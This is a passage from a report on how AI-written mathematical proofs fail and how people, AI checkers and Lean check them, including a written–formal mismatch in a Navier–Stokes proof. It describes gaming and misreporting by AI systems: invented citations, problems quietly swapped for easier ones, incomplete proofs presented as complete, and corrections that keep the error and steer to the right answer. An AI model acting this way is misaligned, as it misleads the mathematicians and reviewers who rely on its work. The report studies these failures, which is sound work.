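Two different distributions can agree in this sense. A fair die and a loaded one agree as long as the loaded die can show every face. But endless tosses of a fair coin do not agree with endless tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The share of heads is certain to settle at 50% for the first coin and 60% for the second, so an event that is certain for one has probability zero for the other. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that adding a smooth function to the Φ⁴₃ measure produces a measure that fails to agree with the original in the same way.

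Some of the AI answers said the opposite. They argued roughly as follows.

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure agrees with a simpler distribution, the free field, about which events have probability zero.
2. Adding a smooth function to the free field does not change which events have probability zero.
3. So adding a smooth function to the Φ⁴₃ measure does not change this either.

The second statement is true, and the conclusion follows from the first two statements. But the first statement is false. Like Kempe's second colour swap, it closely resembles something correct, because the same claim is true of the corresponding measure in two dimensions. Mathematicians have long known that it fails in three.

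This argument's only inference is valid, so a non-specialist who checked only local validity would find no bad step and approve all of it. To find the error, a reader has to ask whether the premise is true, and must know the subject or look it up to answer.

### Four kinds of failure

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures described by the First Proof authors into four kinds. It classifies Hairer's case as an unsupported premise, a claim that the argument depends on but gives no proof or source for.

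Invented citations are easier to check than unsupported premises, because a reader can look for the source. Several answers to Andrew Blumberg's question about algebraic topology cited nonexistent lemmas, and one credited the result to a nonexistent paper. The two kinds of error overlap, though. An answer to Paul Nelson's question relied on a "standard" existence result that is never true as stated. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee count this as an invented citation, but it could equally be an unsupported premise.

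AI systems also replaced the problem with an easier one. Nelson had asked for a single function that works for every member of an infinite family. Some answers instead constructed a different function for each member, which is a weaker problem with a well-known solution. In some of these answers the AI system acknowledged the change, but in others it did not.

In the remaining kind of failure, the pieces of an argument do not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The best two answers correctly showed how to smooth it near a corner, but went wrong when combining the local smoothings. One assumed that the regions around the corners can be kept apart from those around the edges, but every edge ends at a corner. The other smoothed the corners first, which changed the nearby edges so that its method for smoothing edges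 no longer applied. Abouzaid thought both proofs could be repaired, but only with a lot of calculation.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight new proofs. They could not use the models that First Proof had tested, so they put three of the questions to an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight proofs were wrong. An automatic search matched 16 of their 22 citations to real papers and left six unresolved, but none was confirmed to be fabricated. Yet every proof relied on an unsupported premise. One repeated the false claim about the free field and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

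They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "standard argument" and "clearly" and uses another model to judge whether the claim needs support. It found an unsupported premise in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase near the error. One of these applied a real theorem where its conditions do not hold. The audit included no sound proofs, so it does not measure how often the tool would object to one. Eight proofs on three questions are also too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

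### How the authors found the flaws

First Proof often uses global objections of the kind discussed earlier. Nikhil Srivastava's question was about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. He noticed that the AI's proof never used an essential fact about real roots. Since the inequality fails for polynomials in general, the strategy could not work.

Shmuel Weinberger asked whether spaces of a certain kind can exist. The AI's proofs that they cannot used only two general properties of such spaces. Weinberger knew of a published construction that has both properties, and the same reasoning would wrongly rule it out, so every proof of this type had to fail. He also refuted a theorem in the proofs with a simple counterexample, sliding a straight line along itself.

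Abouzaid knew that the proofs about his surfaces must have a gap, because they included no discussion of whether the choices made at different corners and edges were compatible. But he found the actual error in one of them only after reading it carefully.

All of these readers already knew the answer and had written their own proof. Someone reading an AI-written proof of a new result has neither advantage, so these cases probably show expert checking at its best.

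### Citations in place of the hardest step

A few months later, First Proof ran a more formal test of GPT-5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on top of existing models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, since one system returned nothing for one problem. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The editors passed 17 solutions with minor revisions or none, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected 19.

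The editors' summaries of the 22 failed solutions mention only five in which the system admitted that its proof was incomplete. In one of those five, the system then went on largely as if the proof were complete.

Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest steps. One correct solution even explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. GPT-5.5 Pro failed on five problems, each time relying on outside results instead of proving the hardest step.

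| Subject | What GPT-5.5 Pro offered for the hardest step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Two lemmas, credited to sources that do not contain them | Rejected |
| Geometry | A theorem equivalent to the question, credited to a paper that does not contain it | Rejected |
| Equations with random noise | A misquoted theorem, with "everywhere" instead of "almost everywhere" | Rejected |
| Combinatorics | "Standard arguments" that are not enough, with irrelevant references | Rejected |
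| Operator algebras | A reference to a paper, without any explanation of how to apply it | Major revisions |

The geometry proof assumed what it was supposed to prove, so its remaining steps, though correct, did not help establish the result. In the probability proof, the steps outside the two lemmas also appear to be correct, but one lemma is slightly stronger than a conjecture that nobody has proved. A citation looks the same whether the result is in the source, would take an afternoon to prove, or is an open problem, so a reader cannot judge the size of the gap from the citation alone.

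Even the referees could not always tell how serious a gap was. A combinatorics proof from one of the university systems cited two references for a key claim, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After long thought, the referees concluded that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

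The misquoted theorem is probably the hardest of these errors to notice. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with probability zero, but the proof needed a result with no exceptions. The theorem exists and is relevant, so a reader who checked only that the source was real would have missed the error. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate it.

This pattern makes random spot-checks even less useful, because padding makes a random line less likely to come from the hardest step. If that step fills half a page of a 12-page solution, a randomly chosen line comes from it only about 4% of the time. A reader who instead checked every outside result the proof depends on would have reached the flaw in all five cases, although she might not have recognised it.

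### Better systems and more proofs

First Proof (2026) reported much better results in October. ProofCouncil, a university system that combines several models, solved nine of ten new problems. In the second batch, it had solved six and returned nothing for one. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, compared with five for GPT-5.5 Pro in the second batch. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

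The earlier calculations in this report assumed a 30% chance that an argument is flawed, which happens to match GPT-6 Astra's three failures on ten problems. But ten problems is a small sample, and the model's true failure rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The third batch also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they have no proof. If this works, readers will have fewer flawed proofs to check.

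There are now far more AI-written proofs than thirty referees can read at a meeting. In the same month, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal in research mathematics. If there was one proof for each problem, these 17 make up about 5% of the total. The 5% is a minimum for the share with errors, because it leaves out any that nobody had found by then.

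### How well AI systems locate errors

Checking an AI's final answer is much easier than checking its reasoning, but it misses many flaws in that reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 117 cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 58. Checking the answers against a key would therefore have missed 59 of the 88 flawed solutions. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers out of 31 and no sound solutions.

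Guo and colleagues also tested AI checkers, using a score that combines the share of flawed solutions a checker catches with the share of its objections that are justified. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 76%, or 83% when it judged the solutions one step at a time. If flaws are as common in the whole test set as in the 146 problems, a checker that rejected every solution would score about 75%, only slightly below Gemini's 76%.

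Finding the first bad step is harder than judging a whole solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models solutions that all contained an error and asked where the first one was. The solutions came from two collections, one of school word problems with about six steps per solution and one of harder competition problems with about 13. The models tried each problem with the flawed solution alone, then with a correct solution beside it. In a third version, the models first rewrote the correct solution to follow the flawed one as closely as possible.

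| Checker and problems | Flawed solution alone | With a correct solution | With a matching correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, school | 18% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, school | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, school | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Random guess, competition | 10% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, competition | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, competition | 24% | 40% | 48% |

GPT-4o failed to locate the first error in more than half of the competition solutions, even when it was given a correct solution. A correct solution may use a different method or combine several steps, so the checker cannot just compare it with the flawed one line by line. Models that could solve a problem were only slightly better at finding the error in someone else's attempt.

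Qwen2.5-72B-Math located fewer first errors when it was given more help. In the school problems, it located 45% by itself, 30% with a correct solution, and 19% with its own corrected version of the solution it was checking. When asked to correct a solution, it often left the original error in place and added later errors that made the final answer come out right. In one such case, it got the same step right when it solved the problem from scratch.

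Accuracy was lower on the longer solutions, but length alone may not be the reason. Those solutions also involved harder mathematics and had more steps that a checker could wrongly pick. GPT-4o did about three times as well as random guessing on the school problems and four times as well on the competition problems. Measuring the effect of length would require putting the same error into short and long versions of the same argument.

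These models date from 2024, and the results probably understate what current models can do. In Sun's more recent test, discussed earlier, GPT-5.4 misjudged about a quarter of the valid proofs and a quarter of the invalid ones when it read them whole. If an argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, approval from a checker like this lowers the chance to about 12%, and a rejection raises it to about 58%. But that test was small, and the model had to judge only whether each proof was valid, not locate the error. It also had no correct solution to refer to, so the test does not show whether newer models still overlook errors when given a correct solution.

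Models can also make mistakes that they are able to detect. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write proofs in a simple formal notation that a program can check. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when given them separately. This supports checking steps one at a time, as the systems that rewrite arguments into self-contained pieces do. However, these were short, abstract proofs in which each step had an exact meaning. A model given the false premise about the free field separately may still accept it, because it sounds like a textbook fact.

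### How well people find errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on supervising AI record only whether a judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a flawed argument may have objected to a sound step and missed the flaw. The researchers therefore assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Experts had confirmed the reasoning in these solutions or marked the errors. On some tasks, human experts were better at finding flaws than the best models of early 2025.

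Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Those who could read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, so the unaided readers had missed many flaws that they could have recognised if someone had pointed them out. But summaries are much easier to check than research proofs, and a reader may not be able to judge a criticism of a proof she does not understand.

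The referees in First Proof's second batch agreed on most verdicts, but this does not show how many errors they missed. Nobody had planted errors in the solutions, so there was no known total to compare with the number they found. The referees also had limited time. Thirty of them wrote two or three reports on each of the 39 solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting, so each refereed about three or four solutions. They probably had about half as much time per solution as the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spend on an average paper, although these solutions were no longer than 12 pages.

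Writing quality was a poor guide to correctness. The referees found GPT-5.5 Pro's combinatorics solution generally lucid and readable, but its most important step was missing. The same model's solution to a lattice problem was "not well written" but essentially flawless. A topology solution from another system was mathematically correct, though it never defined one of its main terms and one referee called it the most poorly written of the four. Another referee said a correct proof was hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were so tangled.

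Recchia and colleagues suspect that judges who are unsure of a subject rely more on shortcuts, including how fluent an argument sounds. This is plausible, since AI systems can write confidently about results that do not exist. But we cannot test it with the referee reports, because the clear and clumsy solutions contained different mathematics. A proper test would give readers the same flawed argument in polished and clumsy versions and count how many readers of each version found the flaw. Clumsy writing might not help readers find it, since those who struggle with every sentence have less attention left for the flawed one.

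## What a machine-checked translation says about the original text

A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to sample. AI systems can now write a long proof in prose and then translate it into Lean, but this avoids the difficulties of checking prose only if the two versions match. OpenAI published its best-known proof of 2026 in both forms, and they did not match.

### A 166-page proof and its Lean version

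The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it can. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

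Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct. Reading the 166-page manuscript was harder. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

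Much of the trust in the manuscript therefore came from the Lean version. But the Lean version supports the written argument only if it follows that argument.

### Four derivatives or five

It doesn't always do so, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed in October. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which is about a smooth function F that repeats in two directions. Let N be the operation of taking the slope of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions give these bounds, where C and K don't depend on F:

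- Written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs break F into waves and add up bounds on their sizes. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves of frequency k have size at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Undoing the slope can multiply a wave by about k, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by about kᵐ, which leaves at most about 1/k³. There are about k waves with frequencies near k, so the total is at most about 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + ⋯, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that requires a bound of 1/k⁴ instead, so F needs m + 5 bounded derivatives.

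The written calculation appears to be right, so the four-derivative bound is probably true, but the Lean program never checked it. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem using a weaker bound. Only someone who reads the written proof can tell whether it needs the four-derivative bound anywhere.

The other difference is in a bound on pressure, which helps to show that two solutions of the same equations must be identical. The written proof relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operation instead, so its bound depends on how steeply the difference between the two solutions changes from place to place, while the written bound depends only on how large the difference is. Neither bound is a weaker form of the other. The Lean bound holds at every moment, while the written one allows exceptions at a negligible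 set of times, such as isolated moments.

The theorem about the Riesz transform is standard, but the Lean proof doesn't use it. So if the manuscript had misquoted the theorem, as GPT-5.5 Pro misquoted one in First Proof's second batch, the Lean check would not have exposed the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, only that the Lean version doesn't guarantee it. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, and that independent researchers were still checking the solution in October. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked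 only the one in the code, not the written one that mathematicians are trying to read.

The team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, the model that had produced the Lean version, about each mismatch, it described the problem in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which passage to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatches by itself.

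One mismatch is enough to show that two proofs differ, but showing that they agree requires comparing every passage. A comparison that takes weeks for one proof is not practical for the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October.

### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

Bastounis and colleagues also show how a translation can hide an error. They start from a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and give a false proof of it. The false proof says that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative, so their product is too. But when x is 0, the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. (The claim about the factors is also false, since x − 1 is negative when x is below 1.)

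They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that the program would accept. The model returned a correct proof, which used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A Lean proof along these lines can be very short:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
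```

The `have key` line states the factorisation, and `ring` makes the program check it by algebra. If the model had kept the wrong factorisation, the program would have rejected this line. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed could easily believe that the original proof was right.

Translation can also change a correct proof. In another test, the written proof first rewrote a matrix in a simpler form and then did a short calculation. The model skipped the rewriting and did a similar calculation on the original matrix. Both proofs are valid, but they use different arguments.

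These changes result from how such translations work. The AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the draft proves the statement, but doesn't compare it with the written proof. If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation can't pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text. A model that rewrites an argument in prose may also repair it by accident, but its rewrite can still contain the error.

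Using an AI system to translate the Lean proof back into English and compare the result with the original raises the same problem in reverse. Somebody would still have to check that the new translation is faithful and that its reasoning matches the original.

Bastounis and colleagues warn that this kind of machine check may offer no confidence in the written argument. It should offer a little, because sound proofs always have true conclusions and flawed ones sometimes don't. In Lamport's data, 61% of flawed papers had conclusions that nobody had found to be false. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that a proof is flawed and then learns from Lean that its conclusion is true. The chance that the proof is flawed becomes

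0.3 × 0.61 / (0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7) = 21%.

This still leaves plenty of room for a flaw. A Lean proof known to follow the text closely would be much better evidence.

### Definitions of things that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The author picks one polynomial, p, and defines a as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(a + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

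The algebra is trivial, but the number a may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no n can be a. Lean can accept a version of the remark even when a does not exist, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then sets a to 0 and r to 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

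A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark when a doesn't exist. The theorem states that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every such polynomial whether a exists, even with an oracle that determines whether any given program will eventually stop.

The proof uses the known result that, for any program, one can write a polynomial in at most nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So a exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can decide whether the program stops on any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs to check. A second theorem adds further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition. Each layer makes the problem harder, and no fixed number of stronger oracles is enough for all of them. This is the basis for the paper's informal claim that faithful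 translation is harder than any computational problem.

The theorems apply to a translator that must handle every polynomial on an infinite list, never make a mistake, and always produce either a faithful translation or a refusal. They don't rule out a translator that sometimes outputs "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to do this. A translator could also state "a exists" as a separate claim for the author to prove.

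An ordinary paper is also much easier to deal with than the whole list. An author who defines the smallest number with some property normally proves that such a number exists, and a referee would ask for the proof if it were missing. No human translator could follow a fixed procedure that handled every polynomial either, so the difficulty is not unique to AI.

The Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because nothing in the test required the Lean proof to follow the text. The theorem doesn't explain them, because the four-derivative bound is unambiguous and a translator could have written it in Lean exactly as it stands.

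### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The Lean check establishes that the formal statement is true, unless the checking program has a fault. But people still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether it means what they think it means. If a translator wrote "prime" for "odd" in "there are infinitely many odd numbers", the resulting statement would still be true and provable.

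Such errors happen in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. These comments come from an online discussion rather than a systematic audit, but all the code the users criticised had passed Lean's checks.

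The Navier–Stokes dispute is about the external force. The official problem has four versions, A to D. A proof of A or B would show that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow an external force. Version C clearly permits the force, as Howlett points out in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took the company's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt about whether the result qualifies.

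Most experts had been interested in whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without such a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the method of using a force, replied that all known fluids are under some external force. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the infinite speed in its solution disappears when the force is removed. A Lean proof can faithfully establish the official statement without answering the question that interested most experts.

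On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. The paper comes with a Lean proof, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matches the real problem, and that a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not been released. Even if the new result is correct, it won't show whether OpenAI's manuscript is correct.

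| Question | How to answer it | Answer for OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement true? | Run the Lean program | Yes |
| Does it match the official problem? | Read the formal statement and its definitions | Hansen thinks so |
| Is the official problem the one that matters most? | Ask people who know the subject | Many experts say no |
| Does the Lean proof follow the written one? | Compare them passage by passage | No, in at least two places |
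| Is the written proof correct? | Read all of it | Not yet settled |

Reading the formal statement takes far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI also claims to have solved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. This is a reasonable way to establish that the result is true, but it is not a review of the written proof.

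On the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean with only a four-page note, so there is no full written proof for the code to contradict. He admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. Understanding AI says that it could be wrong only if several checking programs all have unnoticed bugs. That is true of the steps, but the formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times, outsiders had not yet reported checking whether it does.

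### Using Lean to judge written steps

Lean can also help with the written argument if it checks a translation of each step instead of just any proof of the theorem. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to find the first bad step in a proof. A language model divides the written steps into smaller ones and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each. The model then picks out the earliest suspicious steps, states exactly what each one claims, and translates the claims into Lean.

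The system doesn't rely on a translation until it has scored how well the Lean statement matches the written claim. The score is

√(premises × conclusion) × overall match,

where each part is a number from 0 to 1. If the conclusion matches perfectly but only half of the premises do, and the overall match is 0.9, the score is about 0.64. The system revises a translation that scores too low. If the revised version still fails, the result is inconclusive.

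If the translation passes, the system tries to prove the claim in Lean, or to refute it if it looks wrong. Failing to find a proof also counts as inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues tested this on proofs written by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. Using GPT-5.4, the system gave exactly the right answer for 84.5% of 200 university-level problems, compared with 75% when GPT-5.4 read each proof directly. They also tested the system with parts removed, using 350 competition problems.

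| Method | Exactly right (of 350) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 285 |
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof directly | 253 |
| Smaller steps, but no formal checking | 257 |
| Full system with a looser test of the translations | 248 |
| Full system without dividing the steps | 213 |

Formal evidence helped only when the system tested the translations strictly. With a looser test, the system did slightly worse than with no formal checking. Dividing the steps mattered even more. If a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a program that proves c directly from a has not checked either step.

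A language model decides whether each translation matches the original text, so the method still depends on a judgement about the meaning of prose. The system selects suspicious steps to check in Lean, so it may skip a bad step that looks routine. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its errors may be easier to find than those in a proof by a much stronger system.

The method would still be useful for a proof like OpenAI's. If the matching test worked as intended, applying the method to Lemma 8.6 would reveal that the Lean bound assumes five extra derivatives instead of four. The method would then attempt to prove the bound stated in the manuscript. Verifying the whole manuscript would require applying the method to every step in its 166 pages.
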